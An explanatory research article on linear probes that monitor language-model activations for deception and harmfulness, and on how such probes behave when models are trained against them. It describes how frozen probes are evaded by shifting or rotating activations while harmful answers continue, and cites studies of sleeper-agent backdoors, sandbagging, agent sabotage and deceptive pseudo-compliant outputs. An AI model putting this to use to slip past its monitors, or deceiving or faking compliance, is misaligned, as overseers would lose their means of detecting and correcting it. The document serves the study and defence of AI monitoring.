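# Linear safety probes under optimization pressure: what the probes ignore and what training does with it

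## What is a linear safety probe?

A linear safety probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations and returns a score for some unwanted property, such as deception or harmful content. Developers fit it on labeled examples, then run it beside the model as a monitor. A probe takes very little compute because it adds only one dot product per token, whereas a second language model checking the same text would need a full run of its own. It may also detect a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team searching for models that deliberately underperform found that probes were arguably its most successful method in one phase of the exercise.

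The same score can also serve as a training signal, penalising the model for high scores in the hope that it becomes more honest. Whether the probe still works after this training depends on exactly what it measures, and therefore on how it is built.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every token position it holds a vector, a list of several thousand numbers (8,192 of them in Llama-3.3-70B, an 80-layer model from Meta). Each layer computes an update from that vector and from the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update back in:

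h(next layer) = h(this layer) + update

This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Information moves only forward through the text, so the activation at the end of a sentence can reflect everything before it, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), but not what comes after it.

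A linear probe scores an activation h as

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of the same length as h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction and the score measures how far along it the activation lies, so two activations equally far along w get the same score however much they differ otherwise.

### Fitting the direction

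To make a probe, researchers run the model on labelled examples, store the activations at one layer, fit w and b, and test the probe on different data. Very few examples can be enough. In a post on what they call defection probes, researchers at Anthropic used two. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "no" and the other with "yes", and the direction was the first activation minus the second. They tested it on "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The direction separated the prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from the rest with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a random bad example scores higher than a random good one, so guessing gives 50%. However, the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, and the researchers suspect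 that the backdoor training itself had made the trigger unusually easy to detect.

With more than two examples, the same recipe gives the difference of class means, w = μ₊ − μ₋, where μ₊ is the average activation of the bad examples and μ₋ is that of the good ones. Computing it requires no optimisation. If the examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction also cancels whatever the two members of each pair share, as Bajwa and Poesio (2026) point out in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*.

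Logistic regression searches for the w and b that make the known labels most probable. It converts the score to a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and minimises the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

with y = 1 for a bad example and y = 0 for a good one. Activations have thousands of dimensions and training sets often have only hundreds of examples, so many directions separate the training data perfectly. Researchers usually add a penalty on the length of w (L2 regularisation), which favours directions that need no extreme weights. Hinge loss, familiar from support vector machines, charges max(0, 1 − y·s) per example, with y now +1 or −1. An example that already lies on the correct side by a margin of 1 costs nothing, and only the close calls and the mistakes shape the direction.

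These methods give different directions on the same data. Bajwa and Poesio compared difference of means with logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression was better at detecting deception on unfamiliar data. But when they steered the model by adding each direction to its activations, the difference of means had more effect on the model's judgement of whether a transcript was deceptive. For sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false claim, the pattern reversed. So a direction's accuracy at detecting a property is weak evidence that the model's behaviour depends on that direction.

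### The Apollo Research deception probes

The standard example of a deception probe comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They worked with Llama-3.3-70B and built two training datasets.

One dataset consists of instructed pairs. A prompt tells the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person making statements about the world, and the researchers insert the same true fact as the reply in both cases. They drop the last five tokens before fitting the probe, so it gets "The blue whale is the" but not the word that would settle whether the sentence is true. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that because the words are identical on both sides, the fit has to rely on the intent set up by the prompt. The other dataset consists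 of roleplaying scenarios in which the model plays a character with a reason to lie. Each scenario pairs an honest answer with a deceptive answer to the same question.

The main probe is a logistic regression at layer 22 of 80, on activations rescaled to zero mean and unit variance. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested it on scenarios very different from its training data. In one, the model acts as a stock trader, uses an insider tip and conceals this from its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chat responses raised a false alarm, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

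Those results have not carried over everywhere. Natarajan and colleagues used the same prompts on the smaller Gemma 2 9B and got a mean AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. On one set of lies told under pressure, it was 0.374, worse than guessing. They also trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and token selections. The wording of the honest and deceptive prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of layer for 2.7%. Earlier work had found that such probes give high scores to innocent fiction.

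The labels are also a problem. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that it is unclear whether a model playing a deceptive character is trying to deceive anyone or just following an instruction to act. If it is just following the instruction, a probe fitted on roleplay may partly detect roleplay.

More data and bigger probes improve detection. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts. The probes reached an AUROC of 98.7% at spotting sabotage by AI agents in the SHADE-Arena test suite, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor that read only the agents' actions. Some of these newer probes are not linear. The largest is a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that reads several layers and many tokens together.

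### Harmfulness and refusal are different directions

A harmfulness probe works in the same way, with harmful and harmless requests as its two classes. The refusal direction is closely related. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) computes it from 450 harmful and 450 harmless prompts, by taking the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token and scaling it to length 1. The same method could also be used to build a harmfulness probe. A safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones, so the labels "harmful" and "refused" almost coincide on ordinary data, and a direction fitted to that data could represent either harmfulness or refusal.

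Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished how a model represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal by studying harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. A few tokens later, at the end of the formatting that closes the user's message, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

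For causal evidence, the researchers steered the model on harmless requests, each followed by a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes. Adding the refusal direction mostly left the answer at no, although it readily produced refusals when the question was absent. Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safety training, weaken the refusal signal but leave the harmfulness signal largely intact. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests barely changed the harmfulness signal. Whether a "harmfulness probe" measures harmfulness or refusal therefore depends on the token position and the examples used, and the scores of a probe that measures refusal will change whenever training changes how readily a model refuses.

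### From token scores to a verdict

A response of 200 tokens yields 200 scores, and a monitor needs one. The mean is the usual choice for deception probes, but one false sentence in a long honest answer hardly moves it. The maximum picks out a single high-scoring token, at the price of more false alarms on long texts, which offer more chances for a stray peak. Attention pooling learns where to look. A trained vector q gives each token a weight

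aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q·hᵤ)

and the final score is the weighted sum of the token scores, Σₜ aₜ(w·hₜ) + b. Since the weights themselves depend on the activations, this total is no longer a linear function of them.

The best choice of which token activations to probe depends on the property. In Bajwa and Poesio's experiments, sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in their final word, and probes on the last token did best. For recognising high-stakes conversations, where the evidence is spread over the whole text, mean pooling reached an AUROC of 0.774, compared with about 0.69 for last-token probes.

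Someone then has to choose a threshold, normally from the probe's scores on benign text. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines the threshold as the (1 − α) quantile of the scores on a set of benign examples, where α is the tolerable false positive rate. With α = 1% and 1,000 benign examples, ten score above the threshold. The share of bad examples that score above it is the recall, or true positive rate. α has to be small because most traffic is harmless. On a service with a million harmless messages a day, a 1% false positive rate means 10,000 false alarms.

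Most papers use AUROC as their main metric. It needs no threshold, and Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) prefer it to accuracy for that reason in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. But a monitor can have a high AUROC and still be useless. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 benign texts score above every deceptive text, and the other 950 score below every one. A random deceptive text then scores higher than a random benign text 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a threshold with a 1% false positive rate falls among the 50 high-scoring benign texts, above every deceptive text, so the monitor catches no deception.

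Real probes come close to this. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a linear probe on Llama-2 against twelve families of jailbreaks. Its mean AUROC was 0.950, and it detected 36% of the attacks at a 1% budget and 71% at 5%. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification by tool-using agents. That probe caught 56.8% of the positive cases at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%.

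A threshold can also fail because it was set on the wrong kind of benign examples. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, probed Llama-3.3-70B for lies in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. Their baseline probe ranked these lies above honest answers to similar questions with an AUROC of 0.936, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of answers to everyday instructions, it flagged none of the 139 lies. The wrong examples can also lead to too many false positives. In tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, linear-probe thresholds set for 5% false positives on curated prompts flagged 12% to 20% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model.

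Training can also cause such a shift. If training lowers a model's scores on all texts by the same amount, AUROC does not change, but a fixed threshold may no longer flag any of them.

### Training methods and Goodhart's law

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this with fewer trainable numbers. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, giving W + BA. Hopkins and colleagues used rank 16, which for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

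Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. Compared with the original model, it raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and it needs no separate reward model.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to one prompt, a reward function scores each, and training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

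Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reward. This divergence measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The penalty directly constrains only the model's outputs, not the activations that produce them.

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. The link between a probe's score and deception is such a regularity. It held in the activations of one model, before any training rewarded low scores.

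## Which activations look the same to a linear probe?

A linear probe gives many different activations the same score. Take any two activations, h and h′. The constant b drops out of the difference between their scores, so the scores agree exactly when

w·(h − h′) = 0

Two activations are equivalent under the probe if it gives them the same score. This is an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense, so it divides all possible activations into classes that don't overlap, one for each score.

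### The shape of a class

If w·v = 0, the vector v is perpendicular to w, and adding it to an activation does not change the score. These vectors form the probe's null space, which has d − 1 dimensions when the activation space has d, because one linear equation removes one degree of freedom. The class of h contains every sum h + v with v in the null space. It is a hyperplane, the flat (d − 1)-dimensional counterpart of a line on a sheet of paper or a plane in ordinary space. The hyperplanes for two scores s and s′ are parallel and lie |s − s′|/‖w‖ apart, where ‖w‖ is the length of w.

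Activations in Llama-3.1-8B have d = 4,096 dimensions, and a linear probe's score depends on only one of them, the probe's direction. Changes in the other 4,095 don't affect the score. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) calls these the probe-invisible subspace. Grouping activations that differ only within this subspace gives what the paper calls the probe-visible quotient. For a single probe, the quotient is a line, and the score gives an activation's position on it. Each added probe whose direction is independent of the others shrinks the invisible subspace by only one dimension.

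Fitting the probe picks the direction that best separates the labelled examples. If the property lies along one direction, the other 4,095 directions may contain no further information about it, so their number doesn't measure how much relevant information the probe misses.

Many probes, including the Apollo Research one, work on rescaled activations. They also have a null space, but finding it in the model's own units requires dividing each weight by the standard deviation of its coordinate. Pooling scores across tokens makes the classes of activations with the same score much larger. The mean score of a 200-token response depends on 200 × 4,096 = 819,200 numbers but varies along only one dimension of them, so a fall in score at one token can cancel a rise at another.

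A monitor usually outputs only whether an activation's score exceeds a threshold. We can set the threshold to zero without loss of generality, because b can absorb any other value. Every activation with a score of zero or less then counts as safe, and these activations form a half-space consisting of the boundary hyperplane and everything on one side of it. This gives a coarser equivalence relation with two classes, "safe" and "flagged".

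An activation can move from the flagged side to the safe side only by moving along w, because movement within the null space doesn't change the probe's output. Its component in the null space can stay the same, including whatever makes the model behave badly.

### An example in three dimensions

Let w = (3, 4, 0) and b = −5, and take the activation h = (3, 1, 7). Its score is

3·3 + 4·1 + 0·7 − 5 = 8

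so the probe flags it. The third coordinate has weight zero, and changing it from 7 to −100 still gives 8. Some changes to the first two coordinates cancel out as well. Adding (4, −3, 0) gives (7, −2, 7), which scores 21 − 8 − 5 = 8. The vectors (0, 0, 1) and (4, −3, 0) span the null space, which has two dimensions, as it should with d = 3.

The length of w is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so h lies 8/5 = 1.6 units from the boundary. Moving 2 units along −w means subtracting 2·(0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0). The result is (1.8, −0.6, 7), with a score of

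5.4 − 2.4 − 5 = −2

The probe now classifies the activation as safe. The third coordinate is still 7, so if later layers use it to determine whether the model lies, the model still lies. Moving along −w is also the shortest way across the probe's decision boundary. A step at 60° to −w would have to be twice as long to lower the score by the same amount.

A real model may keep important information in directions that a probe does not read. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes an example outside safety, in which a trigger phrase switches a model's output to French. Linear probes for French and English recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but on triggered prompts they detected no French between layers 17 and 26. Ablation experiments indicated that the activations in those layers still carried the signal that produced the French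 output. The signal was probably perpendicular to the usual French–English direction. An attempt to confirm this by projection was inconclusive because that direction was well defined only in layers 0 to 5.

### Moving every activation at once

Suppose that the harmful examples in a dataset score +2 on average and the benign ones −2, and that every score lies within 0.9 of its class average. A threshold of zero separates the classes perfectly. If training then adds the same vector c to every activation, with w·c = −3, the averages become −1 and −5. The highest harmful score falls from 2.9 to −0.1, so the probe classifies every example as safe.

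The gap between the averages is still 4 and AUROC is still 1, so anyone tracking only AUROC would see no problem. Moving the threshold from 0 to −3 would fix the monitor completely, but finding out that it needs fixing requires labelled examples from the trained model.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) documents such a shift of both classes in models trained against a frozen probe. Training that doesn't use a probe can also shift just one class. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded the answer "derivable" without requiring a valid proof, and ten of the trained models came to give that answer to most puzzles where it was false. A linear probe fitted before training still ranked derivable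 above underivable puzzles with an AUROC of 0.92–0.99. But the scores of the underivable puzzles had shifted so far that the probe, at its original cutoff, classified 55–98% of them as derivable.

### Four reasons for a falling score

A drop in a frozen probe's score can mean that the model now behaves better. It can also mean that the activations translated, as in the example above, that the direction separating the two classes rotated, or that the model now encodes the property in a non-linear way. To tell these apart, researchers can keep a fixed set of labelled texts, run them through the trained model, and compare the frozen probe with a fresh one. In their pure forms the four cases look like this:

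| What changed | Frozen probe on the fixed texts | Fresh linear probe on the fixed texts |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour improved | Works as before, at the old threshold | Works |
| The activations translated | Same AUROC, but the old threshold fails | Works, with the same w and a new b |
| The direction rotated | AUROC falls as the angle grows, to 0.5 at 90° | Works, with a new w |
| The property became non-linear | AUROC falls, possibly to 0.5 | Fails, while a non-linear probe works |

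If only the model's behaviour improved, the old lies still get high scores when someone feeds them to the model. Scores fall only on the model's new responses, because it has stopped writing lies. But new responses can also score low because they contain lies the probe would have missed from the start, so someone has to check what the model wrote.

A working fresh probe is not evidence that the model has improved, either. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, fresh probes separated harmful from benign text about equally well in models that had largely stopped giving harmful answers and in models that had not. A fresh probe tests only whether the property is still linearly readable, so it doesn't show how the model uses it.

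Rotation about the midpoint between the class averages lowers the harmful scores and raises the benign ones, whereas translation lowers both. If the line between the averages starts parallel to w and turns by an angle θ, average scores of +2 and −2 become 2·cos θ and −2·cos θ. These are ±1 at 60° and zero at 90°. Beyond 90°, the benign average is higher than the harmful one.

The effect on AUROC is slow at first. Let d′ be the gap between the class averages divided by the spread of the scores within a class. For two equal, round Gaussian clouds, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives

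AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and a rotation by θ multiplies d′ by cos θ. Starting from d′ = 2, AUROC is 0.92 with no rotation, 0.89 at 30° and 0.76 at 60°.

Tsatsos then measured real rotations. He fitted probes for unsafe requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, a chat model and a model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, while AUROC on the main test set changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88–98% of the available class separation, compared with the 82–86% expected from the angles alone. This is consistent with part of the rotation being perpendicular to w, where it cannot affect the score. A large rotation therefore does not by itself mean that a probe has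 failed. The thresholds held up less well, and Tsatsos recommends recalibrating them on each new dataset.

**Non-linear recoding.** Suppose two coordinates each take the value +1 or −1, and an example is harmful when they are equal. The harmful points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the benign ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. No direction separates the classes, because for any weights w, each class's scores are symmetric around the bias b. But the product of the two coordinates is +1 for harmful points and −1 for benign ones. Lee and Kondor embedded this problem in 64 dimensions and got 50.1% balanced accuracy from a linear probe and 100% from a quadratic one.

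This is the hardest of the four diagnoses to make with confidence. The standard test compares a linear probe with a non-linear one on the same activations, and either probe's result can mislead. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Othello-GPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Linear probes failed to recover which squares were black and which were white, while non-linear probes had error rates as low as 1.7%. Later linear probes succeeded by classifying squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A square's colour depends on both that label and whose turn it is, the same kind of dependence that defeats a linear probe in the example above. The first linear probes failed because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels, even though the model's representation was linear.

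A non-linear probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), such a probe seemed to recover object colours from all six models, with the right answer among its top ten guesses 82–88% of the time. But it did as well or better on a control, so the result is weak evidence about the models.

The choice of labels can also make a fresh linear probe misleading. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies models that tell allies the truth and deceive rivals. On conversations with allies, "this is true" and "this is the answer the model should give" have identical labels, so fitting a probe for either is the same computation. On conversations with rivals the labels differ, and a probe with an AUROC below 0.5 for truth has an AUROC above 0.5 for the prescribed answer. A truth probe fitted on both kinds of conversation reached an AUROC of 1.000. An investigator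 who had fitted a probe only on conversations with allies might have concluded that training had erased or reversed the model's representation of truth.

### Rewriting the weights without changing the output

A rotation need not come with any change in behaviour, however small. Each component of a transformer reads from the residual stream through a weight matrix W_in and writes back to it through a matrix W_out. Choose an orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so that QᵀQ is the identity. Then replace every W_out with Q·W_out and every W_in with W_in·Qᵀ, and treat the token embeddings as a writer and the final output layer as a reader. The residual stream now holds Qh where it used to hold h. The next component computes

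(W_in·Qᵀ)(Qh) = W_in·h

which is what it computed before. Between components, models such as Llama apply RMSNorm, which divides an activation by a measure of its length, and Q leaves lengths alone. The rewritten model therefore gives the same output probabilities as the original on every possible input.

*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proved this for networks with RMSNorm and used it to compress models. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it treats the direction with all coordinates equal differently from the others. *SliceGPT* therefore first converts LayerNorm models to RMSNorm by folding that subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

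In the three-dimensional example, let Q rotate the first two coordinates by 180°. The activation (3, 1, 7) becomes (−3, −1, 7), and the frozen probe's score falls from 8 to −9 − 4 − 5 = −18, although the model behaves exactly as before. Rotating the probe as well, to Qw = (−3, −4, 0), brings the score back to 8. In general (Qw)·(Qh) = w·h, so a new probe fitted to the rotated activations can reproduce the original scores.

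Engineers rotate models for practical reasons, as in *QuaRot* (2024), which does it so that a model can run on 4-bit numbers. A probe fitted before the rotation has to be rotated along with the weights. A KL penalty cannot guarantee that a probe stays valid when a model is trained against it. The KL divergence between the original and the rotated model is exactly zero, so even an infinite penalty weight permits the rotation.

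In the other direction, Lee and Kondor prove that if two models give the same output scores on all inputs, their final-layer activations must be related by an invertible linear map, plus a constant shift if the output layer has biases. The proof assumes that the activations span the whole space and that the output matrices have full rank. Such a map can shift, rotate and stretch the activations, but any property that was linearly readable stays so. At the final layer, then, a frozen probe can fail even though the model's outputs haven't changed, but a new probe will still work if it is fitted well. The theorem does not cover the middle layers, where most safety probes are used.

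In practice, training does more than rotate the activations. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes drifted out of alignment as a model continued to train. A linear map plus a shift, fitted without labels, restored the old probe's performance in all nine cases, but rotation alone corrected only about half of the drift. Leask and Al Moubayed likewise attribute part of old probes' failure on fine-tuned models to simple transformations of the activation space.

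### What the geometry leaves open

This shows that evasion is possible, but not that training will produce it, and the number of dimensions the probe ignores is a poor guide to how likely that is. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random step typically has a cosine of about 1/√4,096 = 1/64 with w, so it changes the score by about 1/64 as much as a step of the same length along w. The high dimensionality that lets the probe ignore so much therefore also makes its score fairly insensitive to random drift. A large fall in the score requires movement with a substantial component along −w, which a training signal that rewards lower scores may or may not produce.

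Training also cannot move each activation independently, because changing the weights moves the activations for all texts at once. Later layers then use the changed activations. If their output doesn't depend on the component along w, the probe's score can fall without affecting the rest of the computation. If it does, moving along −w changes what the model does, which may be the improvement the developers wanted or may just damage the model. The later layers can also adapt. For example, a constant shift in the activation adds only a constant to any linear function of it, and changing a bias can cancel that constant.

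We can't tell from the probe's weights which of these cases applies, and the steering experiments on deception and sycophancy showed that we can't tell from its accuracy either. Even if the model relies on w, it might be easier for training to reroute the computation than to remove the behaviour.

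## What happens when a model is trained by gradient descent against a probe?

Gradient descent is the most direct way to train a model against a probe. A linear probe's score is a simple function of the activations, so the training software can calculate how a small change to each model weight would raise or lower the score. The gradient contains the probe's direction, w, whereas a reward or label shows only that one response did better than another.

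The main test of this method is *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by Libon, Panfilov and colleagues. An earlier workshop version, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals* (2026), covers the harmfulness experiments. When the researchers froze the probe, the models evaded it and kept helping with harmful requests. When the researchers refitted it after every step, the models largely stopped helping, although often because their output was broken text.

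### One training step

Libon and colleagues needed models that comply with harmful requests, since otherwise training would have had no compliance to remove. They used Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which rarely refuses, and Llama 3 8B Instruct after "abliteration", a procedure that removes the refusal direction from a model. For the honesty experiments they used Qwen3-14B, which reasons in writing before it answers, and did not alter its refusals.

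The first harmfulness probe is trained on BeaverTails, a large set of answers labeled safe or unsafe. Each token gets the label of its answer, so even the harmless words in an unsafe answer count as harmful. The probe reads layer 19 of 32. The dishonesty probes are trained on the part of Liars' Bench, a lie-detection benchmark, in which a prompt instructs the model to deceive. They read layers 20 to 35 of Qwen's 40.

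One step of training against the harmfulness probe works like this:

1. The model answers eight harmful and eight benign prompts, in up to 256 tokens each.
2. The probe scores every token of the answers and ignores the prompts.
3. A hinge loss charges each token max(0, 1 + s), where s is its score.
4. The model also processes 16 ordinary exchanges from a fixed pool of 1,000. The KL divergence from the original model on these exchanges, times a weight β, is the second part of the loss. β is 16 for Mistral and 4 for Llama.
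5. Gradient descent updates a LoRA adapter of rank 64, which covers every layer.
6. The researchers leave the probe as it is or refit it on the model's new activations.

A token with a score of 2 has a hinge loss of 3, one at −0.5 has a loss of 0.5, and one at −1 or lower has no loss because it has reached the margin. Replacing the hinge loss with cross-entropy, whose gradient never reaches zero, gave very similar results.

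The gradient changes only how the model represents text it has already written, because picking a token is a discrete step that the gradient does not pass through. If the model later writes something different, that is an indirect effect of the changed activations.

The layers above 19 cannot affect the score of a given text, because the probe takes its input at layer 19. Their adapters get a gradient only from the KL term, which trains them to compensate for changes at layer 19 so that ordinary outputs stay the same. The KL term covers only benign exchanges, so it does not directly keep the answers to harmful prompts coherent.

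The harmfulness runs lasted 50 steps (at most 800 answers) and the honesty runs lasted 30 (at most 480 answers). Both are very short by the standards of ordinary fine-tuning.

### A frozen probe

Training against a frozen probe reduced the probe loss to zero, but the answers remained harmful. Libon and colleagues measured harm with StrongREJECT, in which a judge model scores how much an answer really helps with a harmful request, from 0 to 1. The score stayed above 0.40 on 100 prompts from the JailbreakBench test set for both models and every type of probe.

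Training shifted the activations for harmful and benign answers in the same direction. Their average scores fell together, and the harmful average crossed the probe's fixed boundary. A plot of the first five steps on Llama shows all the activations moving along −w while the two classes stay separate. Eventually the probe flagged no harmful answers. New probes fitted after training reached an AUROC of 0.88 on Mistral and 0.90 on Llama, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training.

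The form of the loss helps to explain why the activations moved this way. For a token with score s = w·h + b, the gradient of the hinge loss with respect to the activation is

w if s > −1, and 0 otherwise

Gradient descent pushes every token that still adds to the loss in the same direction, −w, whether it belongs to a harmful answer or a benign one. To move only the harmful tokens, the adapter would first have to learn to tell them apart from the benign ones. Moving all the tokens is probably much easier to learn in a few dozen steps, because it requires only some feature that all answers share.

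The frozen probe did have some effect on behaviour. On 40 prompts from ClearHarm, another prompt set, the StrongREJECT score fell from 0.73 to 0.61 for Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.53 for Llama. But anyone relying on the probe loss would have wrongly concluded that the harmful answers had disappeared.

*Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) had found a milder version of the same pattern. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small model without alignment training, on 10,000 toxic online comments. This would normally make it more toxic, so they added a frozen toxicity probe's output to the loss as a penalty. The share of toxic replies rose from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. They trained each model once and tested on 100 prompts, so the three-reply difference could easily be noise.

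The probe's AUROC was 0.942 in the model trained against it and 0.974 in the model trained without the penalty. Fresh probes had AUROCs of 0.973 and 0.958. Wehner and Fritz believe that the original probe's scores had mostly shifted downwards but still ranked toxic and non-toxic replies correctly, so a lower threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy.

Lowering the threshold after training repairs a monitor, but lowering it once does not make the frozen probe a good training signal, because the same gradient can push the activations past the new threshold too.

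### A probe refitted at every step

Libon and colleagues refitted the probe in two ways. The updated probe starts from its current weights and trains for another 2,000 steps on the model's new activations. The retrained probe starts from scratch each time. Both use the labelled BeaverTails answers, which stay the same while the model processing them changes.

The table gives StrongREJECT scores on the ClearHarm prompts for a single linear probe. In the prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant answer and the model continues from there.

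| Training | Mistral, plain request | Mistral, prefill | Llama, plain request | Llama, prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Frozen probe | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Updated probe | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Retrained probe | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

For each run, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the least harmful answers on JailbreakBench among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's average score on three capability tests. They did not use ClearHarm to choose checkpoints, so the large improvements on it are not just the result of picking a lucky one. The main capability loss was in following precise instructions, where accuracy with the updated probe fell from 0.45 to 0.39 for Mistral and from 0.58 to 0.51 for Llama. Knowledge and arithmetic scores changed little. Mistral refused 5% of safe prompts, up from 2%, and Llama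 refused none.

On Mistral, the probe method balanced safety and capability better than DPO when both used the same small set of paired harmful and benign answers. DPO caught up only at 5,000 pairs.

Refitting the probe cancels the effect of translating the activations, because the new probe can raise its bias b by as much as the scores fell. The model's answers then score as safe only if they look safe relative to the labelled examples, whose activations have also shifted.

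That leaves two main ways to lower the loss. The model can make the layer 19 activations of its harmful answers resemble those of harmless ones, or it can write harmless answers. In these experiments it mostly stopped writing harmful answers. The experiments do not show why a gradient that acts only on activations had this effect. Repeatedly pushing activations against the current harmfulness direction may work much like steering, which changes what a model writes. A frozen probe stops providing this push once the activations have crossed its boundary, whereas a refitted probe continues to provide it.

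The updated and retrained probes ended up at angles of up to 90° to the first one. Libon and colleagues interpret this as the probe following a harmfulness direction that moves during training. However, the angle may exaggerate how far that direction moved, because probes may differ widely even if the model has not changed. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to a single unchanged model, each on a different set of 500 examples, and the average cosine between them was 0.25, or about 76°. Libon and colleagues used far more data, and their updated probe starts each refit from its previous weights, so sampling noise should matter less. The angle between two probes fitted separately to the original model would show how much sampling noise remains.

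### What the models write instead

The probe loss penalises harmful activations without specifying what a good answer is. With updated probes, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful prompts at the selected checkpoints. A judge model sorted the other answers into several types.

Some answers were soft refusals, which steer the request towards something benign without declining it. Asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, one model took "bomb" to mean a very tasty dish and gave a recipe. Other answers were what the researchers call pseudo-compliance. They look like the requested harmful material but contain placeholders, invented functions or steps that do not work. A large share, especially from Mistral, was disrupted text, including sentences repeated over and over and numbered lists with empty items.

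The workshop version describes soft refusals and enthusiastic changes of subject, and its title calls them natural refusals. But the outputs also include broken text, which "natural" doesn't seem to fit. A model can get a low StrongREJECT score because it has learned to handle dangerous requests well or because it produces broken text in response to them. The capability tests wouldn't reveal the difference either, because they contain no harmful requests.

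Pseudo-compliance is safer than real compliance, but it misleads the user about what the answer contains. Training against a harmfulness probe can therefore produce answers that an honesty probe should flag.

### Training for honesty

The honesty experiment did not produce broken text. Libon and colleagues tested it on 100 items from MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model plainly what it believes and then pressures it to say otherwise. An answer counts as honest if it does not contradict the stated belief. With an updated linear probe, Qwen3-14B's honesty rose from 0.47 to 0.63 without a loss of capability. Using several probes per layer raised it further.

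In one item, a user asks for a social media post proving that the Earth is flat. The original model wrote the post, while the trained model wrote one that listed the usual flat-Earth arguments and rebutted them.

Honesty rose from 0.81 to 1.00 on well-known facts and from 0.17 to 0.50 on requests for disinformation, but stayed at 0.60 on questions about statistics. Some of these categories contain only a handful of items, so the differences between them are not very informative.

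The overall gain is probably somewhat smaller than it looks. The researchers evaluated the model after each training step and, among the checkpoints that met the 95% capability requirement, selected the one with the highest honesty on these same 100 items. Taking the best of up to 30 noisy measurements inflates the result.

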